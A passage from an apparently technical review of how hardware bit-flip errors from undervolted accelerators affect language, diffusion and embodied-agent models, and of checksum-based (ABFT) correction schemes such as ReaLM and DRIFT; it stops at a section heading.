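K is one of the more robust parts, but enough errors in it still harm the output. When K alone ran at 0.72 V instead of the nominal 0.9 V, without error correction, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B rose by 18.54. The group treats a rise of 0.3 as acceptable. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

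### How one large error spreads through normalisation

The fragile parts were O in both models, FC2 in OPT and Down in LLaMA. All of them feed into a normalisation step, and Xie and colleagues trace the fragility to that step. OPT uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean μ of the hidden state from each entry and divides by the standard deviation σ:

y = (x − μ) / σ

LLaMA uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean. The table applies LayerNorm and RMSNorm to an invented hidden state with four entries, in which an error adds 1,000 to the second. Without the error, the mean is zero, so both methods give the same result.

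| Correct entry | Entry with error | Correct result | LayerNorm with error | RMSNorm with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.34 | −0.571 | 0.006 |
| −1 | 999 | −0.45 | 1.732 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.576 | 0.002 |
| −3 | −3 | −1.34 | −0.585 | −0.006 |

The error changed only one entry, but all four results are wrong. The other three entries used to be far apart and are now almost identical, so little of the difference between them reaches the next layer.

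The longer the hidden state, the larger an error must be to distort its normalisation. An error of size E in one of *n* entries adds about E²/n to the variance, which equals the variance of the healthy entries, σ², when E = σ√n. With 4,096 entries, that is 64 standard deviations. A much smaller error barely changes the other entries, while a much larger one shrinks them all close to zero. Because the block adds the output of O to the hidden state, the error also reaches every later block and distorts the normalisation there.

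Softmax limits the effect of an error in QKᵀ because its outputs are always between 0 and 1. The 8-bit limit on K may also explain part of the gap between K and O, but the experiments don't separate this from the effect of normalisation.

### A few huge errors or many small ones

On OPT-1.3B, Xie and colleagues also held the total error constant and varied the number and size of the individual errors. In robust parts such as K, a few huge errors or a great many tiny ones did little harm. A moderate number of medium-sized errors did the most damage.

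The 8-bit ceiling makes this easier to understand. Suppose the errors add up to one million and the accelerator divides each sum by 16 to return to 8 bits:

| Number of errors | Size of each | Effect on the 8-bit results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | One result is stuck at 127 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 results are off by about 62 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | About one result in 16 is off by 1 |

In the fragile parts, even a few large errors were harmful, but many small errors were acceptable. The correction method in *ReaLM* uses this difference to decide which errors to repair.

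### Errors in the prompt and in the first token

A language model first reads the whole prompt, in a stage called prefill, and stores the keys and values of every token in a memory area called the KV cache. It then generates one token at a time, in the decode stage, reading the cache at each step. In tests with LLaMA-2-7B on summaries and school maths problems, Xie and colleagues found that errors during prefill did more harm than errors during decoding. Prefill errors corrupt the cache that every later step reads, whereas an error during decoding leaves most of the cache intact.

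Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found the same and identified more precisely when an error does the most harm. They tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 tasks, flipping one bit per answer and repeating this ten times for each question. They treated the step that produces the answer's first token separately from the rest of the prompt reading. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models when the flipped bit was in the result of a computation.

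| When the error occurs | ARC (multiple-choice science questions) | HumanEval (short programs) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 76.3% | 42.4% |
| Reading the prompt | 75.7% | 40.2% |
| Producing the first token | 73.4% | 38.5% |
| Producing a later token | 76.2% | 42.0% |

In a multiple-choice task the first token is the answer, so a later error can't change it. In a program the first token influences the tokens that follow. The HumanEval result probably understates the harm from errors in later tokens slightly, because the model could write up to 512 tokens and some of the bit flips came after a short answer had ended.

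Errors do more harm at some later tokens than at others. On one maths problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 errors at every fourth step from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two. They suspect that those two steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation.

### One flipped bit and a constant stream of them

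Two other groups have run large error-injection campaigns. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected over 13 million errors, each flipping one or two bits in a result or two bits in a weight. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked closer to the hardware, flipping bits in the registers that individual instructions use on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU.

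| Study | Size of the models, in weights | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1.3 and 7 billion | High bits of 32-bit sums, at a chosen rate | Perplexity up 18.54 with errors in K alone at 0.72 V |
| Huang and colleagues | 3.8 to 8.5 billion | One bit per answer | Accuracy down by up to about 5 points |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.5 to 32 billion | One or two bits per answer | Performance down 2.28% on average, 13.09% at worst |
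| Chai and colleagues | 0.12 to 3.2 billion | One to eight bits per run | 21.7% of runs abnormal with one flip, 85.6% with eight |

These studies mostly model rare faults, such as a particle from space striking a transistor, so they inject one error into an entire answer. An undervolted accelerator makes errors all the time. For every token, LLaMA-2-7B computes about 1.4 million sums in its Q, K, V, O, Up, Gate and Down layers, or about 44 million bits. At a bit error rate of one in ten million, about four of those bits flip per token. One flip in a 300-token answer corresponds to a rate below one in ten billion. An average loss of 2.28% from a single error is therefore little help in predicting whether a model would still work at a low supply voltage.

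The results of Chai and colleagues need a further correction. They count a run as abnormal if it crashes or any token changes, and most of their abnormal runs were crashes, usually because a flipped bit had corrupted a memory address. A chip that undervolts only its arithmetic would avoid most of those crashes. Of the 200 silent errors they traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses.

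### Where the studies agree

All of these studies find that a few bit positions cause most of the harm. When Chai and colleagues flipped bit 30, the top exponent bit in the 32-bit floating-point format, up to 24% of runs produced a different output without reporting an error, compared with under 1% for the low bits.

The effect of an error therefore depends heavily on the number format. Huang and colleagues rank integers as the most robust, then the 16-bit format float16, then 32-bit floating point, with BF16 last. BF16 has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format but half as many bits in total. Sun and colleagues also found BF16 the least robust, while 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model kept nearly all their accuracy after two flips in a weight. An accelerator that multiplies 8-bit integers has an advantage, although a flipped bit in its 32-bit sums can still cause an error large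 enough to disrupt a normalisation step.

Huang and colleagues also found that Down was the weakest part when they injected errors into the last block of each model, with accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test falling from 82–85% to 72–77%. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they suggest that shrinking a long list into a short one concentrates the error. That fits their experiment poorly, because they flipped bits in a layer's output, after the shrinking had happened, so normalisation seems the better explanation. When they protected only the layers that shrink the list or keep its length, such as O and Down, they recovered 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy while checking less than a third of the matrix work.

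### Where they seem to disagree

Sun and colleagues describe normalisation as a protection rather than a weakness. They show that a wrong value in the Up product spreads through one token's hidden state and then disappears at the next normalisation. Chai and colleagues likewise found LayerNorm the least vulnerable component, with under 2% of its errors reaching the output, compared with 3–6% for attention and feed-forward layers.

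Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what each group measured. RMSNorm can never return a value larger than √n, or 64 for a hidden state of 4,096 entries, so it removes enormous values and a plot of the numbers looks normal again. But in the worked example, it also destroyed the information in the healthy entries. Losing one token's information in a long prompt often does little harm. At the error rates of an undervolted chip, many tokens could be affected at once. Chai and colleagues studied errors that arise inside LayerNorm, while Xie and colleagues studied errors passed to it from the previous layer.

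Chai and colleagues found that the most vulnerable component is the final matrix multiplication, which turns a hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. In their smallest Qwen model, more than 18% of errors in this step changed the output. The *ReaLM* experiments covered only the transformer blocks, so they did not test it.

The groups also disagree about which blocks are most fragile. Xie and colleagues found earlier blocks somewhat more fragile, while Huang and colleagues found the last three or four weakest, though by only a point or two of accuracy in their example. The difference may come from timing, because Huang and colleagues injected these errors while the model produced its first token, when the last blocks have no later layers to dilute an error. During prompt reading, an early error has more blocks left to spread through. Chai and colleagues found no common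 pattern. The first block was by far the weakest in one Llama model, but the weak spots were in later blocks in two Qwen models. A designer who wanted to undervolt only the safe blocks would have to test each model.

### Changed answers and wrong answers

Counting every changed token as a failure exaggerates the harm, and Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured by how much in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*. They flipped one bit in the KV cache of a shared system prompt, the instructions that begin every user's request, and ran Qwen3-8B on several tasks. They studied this as an attack on memory, but the distinction between changed tokens and failed tasks applies to any error. The table shows their results for the top fraction bit of a BF16 value.

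| Task | Correct answers that changed | Changes that made the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 13% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple choice) | 64% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.5% | 59% |

A program can be written correctly in many ways, but a changed name or date is usually wrong. Grouping the requests differently, without any errors, changed 11% of the programs and broke none of them.

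Nearly all the harm from these errors fell on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without them. On TriviaQA, Yamamoto and Matsuura found all of the harm in the 11% of questions where at least one of 16 sampled answers was wrong. A benchmark that is easy for the model will therefore make the hardware look safer than it is on difficult work.

### Larger models, reasoning and agents

Some language models have hundreds of billions of weights, at least 150 times as many as OPT-1.3B and about 30 times as many as LLaMA-2-7B. The leading models in use in 2026 are closed, so outside researchers can't inject errors into them, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

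A model's size alone may not matter much. Sun and colleagues compared five versions of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and saw no trend with size. Chai and colleagues found that the larger of two related models failed less often overall, but more often on some tasks.

The largest model in these studies is Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 41.9 billion weights. A small router sends each token to only a few of its many feed-forward networks, called experts. An error in the first-token step lowered its ARC score by 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the smaller related model without experts. Huang and colleagues consider the two about equally robust to errors in computation. The router is a weak point. When Sun and colleagues flipped bits in the router weights of a different model, with 18.4 billion weights, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, although translation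 quality fell by only about 2%.

Models that reason step by step can recover from some errors. On school maths problems, Sun and colleagues found that bit flips in the computation of the reasoning steps barely affected the final answers. Two flipped bits in a weight still reduced accuracy by about 10%, because the weight stays wrong throughout the computation.

*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on problems from AIME, a maths competition, while flipping bits in their weights at a range of rates. At low rates the answers were fluent but contained faulty logic. As the rate rose, the models began to switch languages or stop early, and finally produced meaningless tokens. Models writing code went straight to meaningless tokens once more than one bit in a billion was flipped.

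That rate is far below the 1% that image networks with clipped 8-bit weights tolerated, and the number format probably explains much of the difference. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so an error rate of one in a billion flips about 112 of them, including about seven top exponent bits. The results at the lowest rate that Wen and colleagues used, one in a trillion, are harder to interpret because such a model would have no flipped bits in most runs. Some of the faulty logic at that rate probably came from the model itself and not from bit flips.

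Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested models with 27 to 30 billion weights as agents, which call software tools and see the results. They repeated 218 tasks for a total of 6,814 runs, most of them with two flipped bits in one weight. Agents sometimes noticed that a malformed command had done nothing and tried again, and they completed the task after 3% to 26% of such mistakes. No agent recovered when its model began repeating a single token until it reached its length limit. Across all tests with the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, the faults increased the amount of text generated by 38%, and these repetitions accounted for 96% of the increase. Errors that barely change accuracy can therefore still use up energy that the lower voltage was meant to save.

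## How can an accelerator correct only the errors that matter?

In the language-model experiments, most errors did little harm, but a few did a lot. An accelerator could let most errors pass and repair the rest if it could measure the size of the errors in a matrix product with little overhead. *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) described such a method for arrays of processors, when the usual protection was to run two or three copies of the hardware and compare the results.

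### Checking a product with sums

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) adds an extra row to the first matrix, containing the sum of each column, and an extra column to the second, containing the sum of each row. The processor then multiplies the enlarged matrices. Take a first matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a second with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The extra row is (4, 6), the extra column holds 11 and 15, and the product is:

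| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The multiplication itself produces the checksums. The 41 is 1 × 11 + 2 × 15, which equals 19 + 22 because multiplying a number by a sum gives the same result as adding the separate products.

Suppose a late signal flips the bit worth 64 in the 43, so the processor stores 107. Row 2 now adds up to 157 instead of 93, and column 1 adds up to 126 instead of 62. Both sums are 64 too high, so the wrong entry is where row 2 and column 1 cross, and subtracting 64 from it restores 43.

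Enlarging the matrices increases the number of multiplications from 8 to 18 for a 2 × 2 product, but by only 0.8% for a 256 × 256 product.

Detecting an error without locating it takes even less computation. Multiplying the extra row by the extra column, 4 × 11 + 6 × 15, gives 134, which should equal the sum of all the entries. With the error, the entries add up to 198. The difference of 64, called the matrix sum deviation, is the total error, but it doesn't show where the error is.

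The checksums can always repair one wrong entry, but not always two. If 19 and 50 were both 64 too high, the sums of both rows and both columns would be 64 too high. The same would happen if 22 and 43 were both 64 too high instead, so the checksums couldn't show which pair was wrong. Huang and Abraham assumed that at most one processor is faulty at a time, but an accelerator running far below its safe voltage constantly violates that assumption.

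ABFT also works only for linear operations such as matrix products and convolutions. Steps such as softmax and normalisation need some other protection, or a voltage at which they make no errors.

### Checksums as a voltage alarm

The simplest use of ABFT at low voltage is to find out when errors begin. *Shavette* (Rinkinen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2024) did this in software on an ordinary AMD graphics card. The card ran VGG-16, an image network, and returned checksums with each prediction. If the checksums didn't match, the computer's main processor rejected the prediction, changed the voltage or clock speed and reran the network. To check the non-linear steps, the card computed them twice with different code.

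At 1,780 MHz, the card's default voltage was 960 mV, and its first errors appeared at 835 mV. Lowering the voltage cut power from 142 to 110 W and energy per prediction by 21%. Across three clock speeds, the energy saving was 18% to 25%, and the checks used at most 3.9% of the energy. On LeNet, a much smaller network, the overhead was 7%, because checksums add relatively more work as the matrices shrink.

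This saving comes from the guardband. Rinkinen and colleagues also ran the card slightly below the point of first failure, where a few hundred errors didn't change the accuracy. But they estimated that a looser error threshold would save only a few more milliwatts.

*SCISSORS* builds the checksums into the systolic array. On a reconfigurable chip, the checks added 11% overhead to a 32 × 32 array and 8% to a 64 × 64 array, and energy efficiency nearly doubled. The checks also caught low-voltage errors in the on-chip memory, which Razor flip-flops in the MAC units would miss. Xie and colleagues use a related design, *Algorithm Level Error Detection in Low Voltage Systolic Array*, as the version of ordinary ABFT they compare with *ReaLM*.

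All of this is easier with integers than with floating-point numbers. Integer sums are exact, so any mismatch means an error. Floating-point sums involve rounding, so the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip, and the check needs a tolerance. The classical tolerance is the number of products in each sum times the rounding unit of the format, and the theory behind it holds only if the result is at most 0.01. For BF16 and sums of 4,096 products, the result is about 32, far above that limit.

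Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, used measurements to set a checksum's error tolerance. He ran 20,000 error-free BF16 products on an NVIDIA T4 and set the threshold so that about one error-free product in a million would raise a false alarm. He then flipped single bits in the results. The check caught 76% of flips in exponent bits, below the 90% target he had set in advance, and 78% of flips in the sign bit. It caught none of the 600 flips in the three lowest fraction bits.

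The AMD experiments found that the four lowest bits of BF16 barely affect a model's quality. The missed exponent flips are a more serious gap, although some of them probably hit entries close to zero or made an entry smaller, which changes a sum only a little. Khosla also cites a test by Ma and colleagues (2025) in which checksums, even with 32-bit floating-point numbers, flagged only one of 15 real machines known to produce silent errors.

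### The cost of repairing everything

Ordinary ABFT starts a repair whenever it detects an error. In an *n* × *n* product, detecting an error takes *n* multiplications and locating it takes 2*n*² more, or 256 and 131,072 for *n* = 256, according to *ApproxABFT* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023). If the checksums can't locate the errors, the accelerator has to ignore them or compute the product again. According to *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020), repairing errors through checksums often takes more work than detecting them and recomputing.

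Running at low voltage and recomputing faulty results saves energy only while errors are rare. A 256 × 256 matrix product has 65,536 sums of 32 bits, or about 2.1 million bits, so even a low error rate per bit can make many products faulty. Energy scales with the square of voltage, so an array at 0.72 V uses 64% of the energy it uses at 0.9 V. If it repeats every faulty product at 0.9 V, it saves energy only when fewer than 36% of products are faulty.

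| Bit error rate | Products with at least one error | Energy compared with 0.9 V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 2% | 66% |
| 1 in 10 million | 19% | 83% |
| 1 in a million | 88% | 152% |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 164% |

The accelerator saves energy as long as fewer than 36% of products need repeating. Above that, it uses more energy than a chip running at normal voltage, as Razor-style replay does on a large array.

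Xue and colleagues changed three things in ordinary ABFT, working with vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images:

- **Detection.** The accelerator ignores a matrix sum deviation below a threshold. In one model, deviations below 100 left accuracy almost unchanged, and most deviations were close to zero.
- **Location.** It also ignores small mismatches in single rows and columns. Three faulty rows and three faulty columns give nine possible places for the errors. In two examples, higher thresholds reduced these to two and four.
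- **Correction.** Where the checksums can't determine the right values, the accelerator sets the suspect entries to zero. This worked better than leaving them alone or spreading the deviation evenly among them, because a zero adds nothing to later layers.

A search procedure sets the thresholds for one matrix product at a time, raising each threshold as far as it can without lowering accuracy too much. Splitting large products into blocks also helped, because a small block is less likely to contain several errors.

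In simulations with four models, the method cut the multiplications spent on checking and repair by 82% at low error rates and 26% at high ones. Accuracy was 2.6% to 73% higher than with ordinary ABFT. Most of the saved work came from raising the detection threshold. At high error rates, where ordinary ABFT can no longer repair much, most of the accuracy came from setting entries to zero. The savings are measured in multiplications and don't include the energy of the whole accelerator.

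### ReaLM counts the large errors

A threshold on the total deviation can't separate one huge error, which the robust parts of a language model tolerate, from many medium ones, which they don't. Xie and colleagues therefore designed *ReaLM* to consider the size and the number of errors together, which they call statistical ABFT. It works as follows:

1. The array compares checksums and records each deviation.
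2. It adds these up to get the total deviation.
3. It computes a threshold, θ_mag = b − (a − 1) × log₂(total deviation).
4. It counts the deviations larger than 2 to the power θ_mag.
5. If the count exceeds a limit, the array computes the product again at the nominal voltage. Otherwise it keeps the result.

The formula follows from a boundary that is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a total deviation D consists of equal errors, which start to do harm when log₂(number of errors) = a × log₂(D) − b. Each error's size is D divided by the number of errors, so at this boundary the base-2 logarithm of the size is log₂(D) − a × log₂(D) + b, which is θ_mag.

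Designers find *a*, *b* and the limit by injecting errors into each part of the model. They choose values that keep the rise in perplexity below 0.3 or the loss of accuracy below 0.5%.

The table applies the rule to an array with 256 checksums, using invented values of a = 1.5, b = 18 and a limit of 10.

| Deviations | Total deviation | θ_mag | Size threshold | Number above it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
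| 1 of 1,048,576 | 2²⁰ | 8 | 256 | 1 | Keep |
| 128 of 8,192 | 2²⁰ | 8 | 256 | 128 | Recompute |
| 256 of 64 | 2¹⁴ | 11 | 2,048 | 0 | Keep |

The first two cases have the same total, so a threshold on the total alone would treat them alike. In a fragile part such as O, the threshold has to be close to zero, so the array would recompute in the first case too.

According to Li and colleagues' summary of the design, the extra hardware consists of a column of MAC units on the right of the array that holds the weight checksums, a row of adders at the bottom that sums the outputs, and a small unit that computes the statistics. On a 256 × 256 array in a 14-nanometre process with a nominal supply of 0.9 V, these circuits add 1.42% to the area and 1.79% to the power.

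### What ReaLM saves

When the K layer of OPT-1.3B ran at 0.72 V, statistical ABFT cut the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29, just inside the accepted limit. The layer also used the least energy at this voltage, a saving of 23%. At higher voltages each operation uses more energy, and at lower ones the array has to recompute too often. For the V product in LLaMA-3-8B, the best voltage was 0.70 V, with an energy saving of 24%.

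Across the layers that Xie and colleagues tested, savings ranged from about 3% for the fragile ones to 35.83% for the best. Each percentage applies to one type of layer and compares *ReaLM* with earlier protection schemes, not with an unprotected chip at 0.9 V. Neither *ReaLM* nor the later summary by Li and colleagues gives a saving for a whole model.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the fragile layers, O and Down, do about 31% of the multiplications in the attention and feed-forward layers. If they saved 3% and all the others saved 24%, the total saving would be about 18%. If all the others matched the best layer, it would be about 26%. These rough figures assume that each layer can run at its own voltage, and that errors in many layers at once do no more harm than errors in one. The experiments lowered the voltage for one type of layer at a time, so they don't test the second assumption.

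Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead of checksums by checking only the fragile layers. Checksums need extra memory reads, and memory access is already the bottleneck for language models on GPUs. Checking every kind of matrix product would also mean rewriting a lot of low-level GPU code for each model design. But their method was designed for rare faults, and an undervolted chip would make errors in the unchecked layers too.

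### Diffusion models can repair some errors themselves

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and running the same network for tens or hundreds of steps, removing a little noise each time. The values inside the network change only slightly from one step to the next. *DRIFT* (Wen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from the same Peking University group as *ReaLM*, uses this similarity as another way to repair errors.

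They first injected errors into DiT, which generates images of a given class, and PixArt, which works from a written prompt. As in *ReaLM*, the errors were bit flips in 32-bit sums. To measure the damage, they generated each image twice from the same starting noise, with and without errors, and compared the two with LPIPS. This score estimates how different two images look to a person and is 0 when they are identical.

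Errors in the low bits made little difference. Errors in the early steps could change what the picture showed, because those steps set its composition. The later steps mostly refine texture, so errors there did far less harm and usually left local noise.

The first transformer block was the most fragile of the blocks. The embedding layers, which encode inputs such as the step number, are small but were about as fragile or more so. Every block uses their output at every step, so an error there reaches the whole network.

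Wen and colleagues also followed single pixel values after an error midway through the process. The value jumped, then moved back towards its error-free course over the following steps. Small errors had often vanished by the last step, while larger ones could leave visible marks. The network probably removes some of the damage because its task at every step is to remove whatever looks like noise.

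### Replacing a wrong value with an older one

*DRIFT* runs the first two denoising steps and the layer that encodes the step number at the nominal 0.9 V and 2 GHz, because these parts are fragile. Everything else runs at 0.68 V, where about three bits in 1,000 are wrong. At that rate, about one 32-bit sum in eleven contains a flipped bit, so a method that recomputes faulty products would be recomputing almost constantly.

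*DRIFT* instead replaces large errors with values from an earlier step, a method Wen and colleagues call rollback-ABFT. Every tenth step, the accelerator saves its matrix products in off-chip memory. When row and column checksums show a deviation at least as large as a flip of the 10th bit, it restores the saved value of every entry where a faulty row crosses a faulty column.

In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the saved results are 18 and 23 in the first row and 44 and 49 in the second. The accelerator replaces the wrong 107 with the saved 44. The correct value is 43, so the error shrinks from 64 to 1 without recomputation. Setting the entry to zero, as *ApproxABFT* does when it can't repair an error, would leave an error of 43.

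Rollback raised the tolerable bit error rate for DiT from one in 100 million to one in 100,000. Adding protection for the fragile steps and layers raised it to three in 1,000.

A rough calculation suggests that rollback replaces far more than a few values at that rate. If flips are spread evenly across all 32 bits, about 6% of the sums have a flip in the 10th bit or higher. In a 32 × 32 block of results, nearly nine in ten rows and columns would then contain a large error, and the accelerator would overwrite about three quarters of the block. Wen and colleagues describe the overwritten values as a small, scattered subset, which fits a lower error rate better. If the estimate is right, much of the error tolerance comes from how little the values change between steps. Other methods use that similarity to skip computations.

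### What DRIFT saves

Wen and colleagues simulated 64 systolic arrays of 32 × 32 units in a 14-nanometre process. They compared two settings with a baseline of 0.9 V and 2 GHz. One lowers the voltage to 0.68 V to save energy, and the other raises the clock to 3.5 GHz at 0.88 V to save time. In the table, Stable Diffusion is an image model built on a UNet, whereas DiT and PixArt use transformers. COCO and DrawBench are sets of captions and prompts.

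| Model and test | Energy at 0.68 V | Time at 3.5 GHz | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, ImageNet classes | 6.02 → 3.86 J (−35.9%) | 0.56 → 0.33 s (1.71×) | 0.115 |
| PixArt, COCO | 28.55 → 17.63 J (−38.3%) | 2.32 → 1.39 s (1.67×) | 0.226 |
| PixArt, DrawBench | 35.68 → 22.05 J (−38.2%) | 2.78 → 1.62 s (1.70×) | 0.193 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, COCO | 2.71 → 1.86 J (−31.2%) | 0.77 → 0.47 s (1.66×) | 0.155 |

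On average, the accelerator can use 36% less energy or run 1.7 times as fast, or gain part of each. The 36% is plausible, because cutting the voltage from 0.9 to 0.68 V saves 43% by the square law, and the checksum circuits add 6.3% to the power. Storing and reloading old values each add about 10% to memory traffic but less than 3% to energy.

The 36% energy saving in *DRIFT* and the 35.83% in *ReaLM* measure different things. *DRIFT* compares a whole model's energy with its energy on a chip at nominal voltage, so the saving includes what comes from removing the guardband. *ReaLM* gives the saving for its best layer compared with other protection schemes.

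Two of the quality scores hardly changed. CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its description, stayed within 0.002 of the baseline in all four tests. ImageReward, which predicts how much people would like an image, moved by at most 0.01. The LPIPS scores show that details of the images did change. Wen and colleagues consider the differences comparable to those from methods that speed up diffusion by reusing old values. One of these methods, TaylorSeer, made DiT 2.82 times faster on its own and 4.40 times faster when combined with *DRIFT*.

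In the same simulations, *ApproxABFT* and the product-dropping method from ThUnderVolt lost image quality at high error rates because they removed too many values. The statistical rule from *ReaLM* preserved quality but recomputed too often. These comparisons assume that bit flips are random and evenly spread, which may be unfair to ThUnderVolt, whose designers simulated the timing of the gates.

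### Leaving the repair to the model

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, instead train the language model to do all the correcting. They assume a chip that detects errors and discards the affected products, much as TE-Drop does. The chip detects errors with a check based on remainders, whereas TE-Drop uses shadow flip-flops.

A chip can carry a small remainder alongside each number, for example the remainder after division by 7. The sum 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 is 39, which leaves a remainder of 4. The remainders of the two products, 1 and 3, also add up to 4. If a flipped bit turns 39 into 103, the remainder becomes 5 and the two no longer match. A single flipped bit changes a number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 7, so this check catches every single-bit flip.

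In the proposed chip, a check after every fourth MAC unit compares remainders. If they disagree, the chip discards the last four products and passes on the previous partial sum. For 12-bit numbers, a 3-bit remainder adds only a few percent to the circuitry. Correcting the errors in hardware instead could take more resources than the multiplications themselves.

McCourt and colleagues simulated this by dropping random blocks of four products while training thousands of language models with 8 million to 930 million weights. They dropped up to 20% of the blocks, depending on the run, and the pattern kept changing, much as in RandBET. They then worked out how large an error-free model would have to be to perform as well as each faulty one. As the faulty models grew, this equivalent size first fell as a fraction of their actual size. Beyond a certain size the fraction rose, which means that larger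 models used a smaller share of their capacity to cope with errors.

Models trained without errors did badly on the same simulated hardware, and at high error rates more training data could make them worse. But a model trained with errors needs more text to reach the same quality, and the extra amount grows with the error rate.

McCourt and colleagues conjecture that a model of any size could keep a fixed share of its capacity if the error rate stays below some threshold. Their largest models had under a billion weights, and they estimate that a test at around 100 billion would take about 10²⁶ operations, similar to the number used to train Meta's Llama 3 405B. They suggest that such models could be orders of magnitude more energy-efficient on future hardware, but they only simulated the errors and didn't measure energy.

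## Can the voltage vary with how critical each step is?

*DRIFT* ran the first denoising steps at full voltage because an error there can change what a picture shows. The effect of an error also varies during a robot's task, since a small wrong turn while crossing a room rarely matters but an equally small error can ruin a grasp. *CREATE*, from the same Peking University group, uses this difference to lower the voltage of a chip running an embodied agent, an AI system that acts through a robot or a character in a simulated world.

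### A planner and a controller

Many embodied agents combine two models. A planner, usually a language model, breaks a task into subtasks, and a much smaller controller chooses each action. Xie and colleagues ran most of their tests on JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its planner has 7.9 billion weights and its controller 61 million. If the task is to get an enchanted golden apple, the planner lists subtasks such as mining logs and crafting a stone pickaxe. The controller picks an action at every step based on the current screen image, usually for hundreds of steps per subtask. If a subtask is unfinished after 600 steps, the planner revises it, and the task fails if it is unfinished after 12,000 steps.

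Xie and colleagues flipped random bits in the results of the matrix products and ran each task at least 100 times. A success rate of 90% over 100 runs is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so small differences between settings could be due to chance. They also tested their methods on simulated robot tasks with four other models. OpenVLA and RoboFlamingo, which turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, replaced the planner, and Octo and RT-1, two small robot-control models, replaced the controller.

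### Why the planner is more fragile

The planner's success rate collapsed near a bit error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the controller's near 10⁻⁴, which is 5,000 times higher. By a rough count, the planner computes 1.2 billion 24-bit sums per plan, so about 600 bits per plan are wrong at the error rate where it fails. At the controller's limit, about one sum in 400 contains a wrong bit.

Part of the gap comes from how the agent uses the two models. The planner runs once and its plan guides hundreds of steps, so one bad instruction can send the agent to do irrelevant work. The controller runs at every step, so its next decision can correct a bad one, and often several actions would do equally well.

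The rest of the gap comes from how values are distributed inside the models. In large language models, a few entries of the hidden state are much larger than the others, and these outliers make it easier for an error to distort the normalisation that follows. In one example, a single error moved the mean used in the planner's normalisation from 5.36 to 9.93. The controller's values are more even, and all its layers were about equally robust.

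The controller's tolerance for errors also depends on the task. Success at mining logs or stone fell abruptly above an error rate of 10⁻⁴, while success at collecting wool or chicken fell gradually. Xie and colleagues suggest that mining needs a fixed sequence of actions, whereas chasing an animal involves so much chance that the controller has to adapt anyway.

Mining logs has two phases. While the agent looks for trees, an error only makes it wander slightly off course. While it chops, it has to hit particular blocks in a precise order, and a few misaligned strikes can stop it from finishing.

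In *ActTune*, Zou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness with errors caused by low numerical precision instead of low voltage. They sorted a robot model's actions into three groups by pattern of movement, then cut the model's activations to 4 bits for just eight actions in an otherwise normal run. Success fell from 95% to between 42.5% and 45% when those actions came from the most sensitive group, but stayed between 92.5% and 95% when they came from the most robust group.

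### When a lower voltage uses more energy

A classifier does the same amount of work whether its answer is right or wrong. An agent that makes mistakes takes more steps, so the useful measure is the energy per completed task:

E ∝ V² × (average steps per attempt) / (success rate)

Lowering the voltage from 0.9 V to 0.75 V cuts the energy of each step to (0.75 / 0.9)², or 69%, of what it was. If the agent then needs 44% more steps, it saves no energy, because 0.69 × 1.44 is about 1.

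Failures use even more energy, because a failed task runs to the step limit. Suppose an agent always succeeds in 1,000 steps at 0.9 V, but at 0.75 V it fails 5% of the time and each failure lasts 12,000 steps. The average attempt at 0.75 V takes 1,550 steps and uses 8% more energy than at 0.9 V, and the energy per completed task is 13% higher. Xie and colleagues count failed tasks this way. Without protection, their agent almost never succeeded at 0.75 V.

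Zou and colleagues measured the effect on a real GPU running a robot model called π0.5 in a simulated environment. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, one standard compression method gave 97.8% success and used 1,663 joules per success. With 4-bit activations, success fell to 60.8% and energy per success rose to 2,965 joules, slightly more than the 2,836 joules of the original 16-bit model.

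### Clamping impossible values to zero

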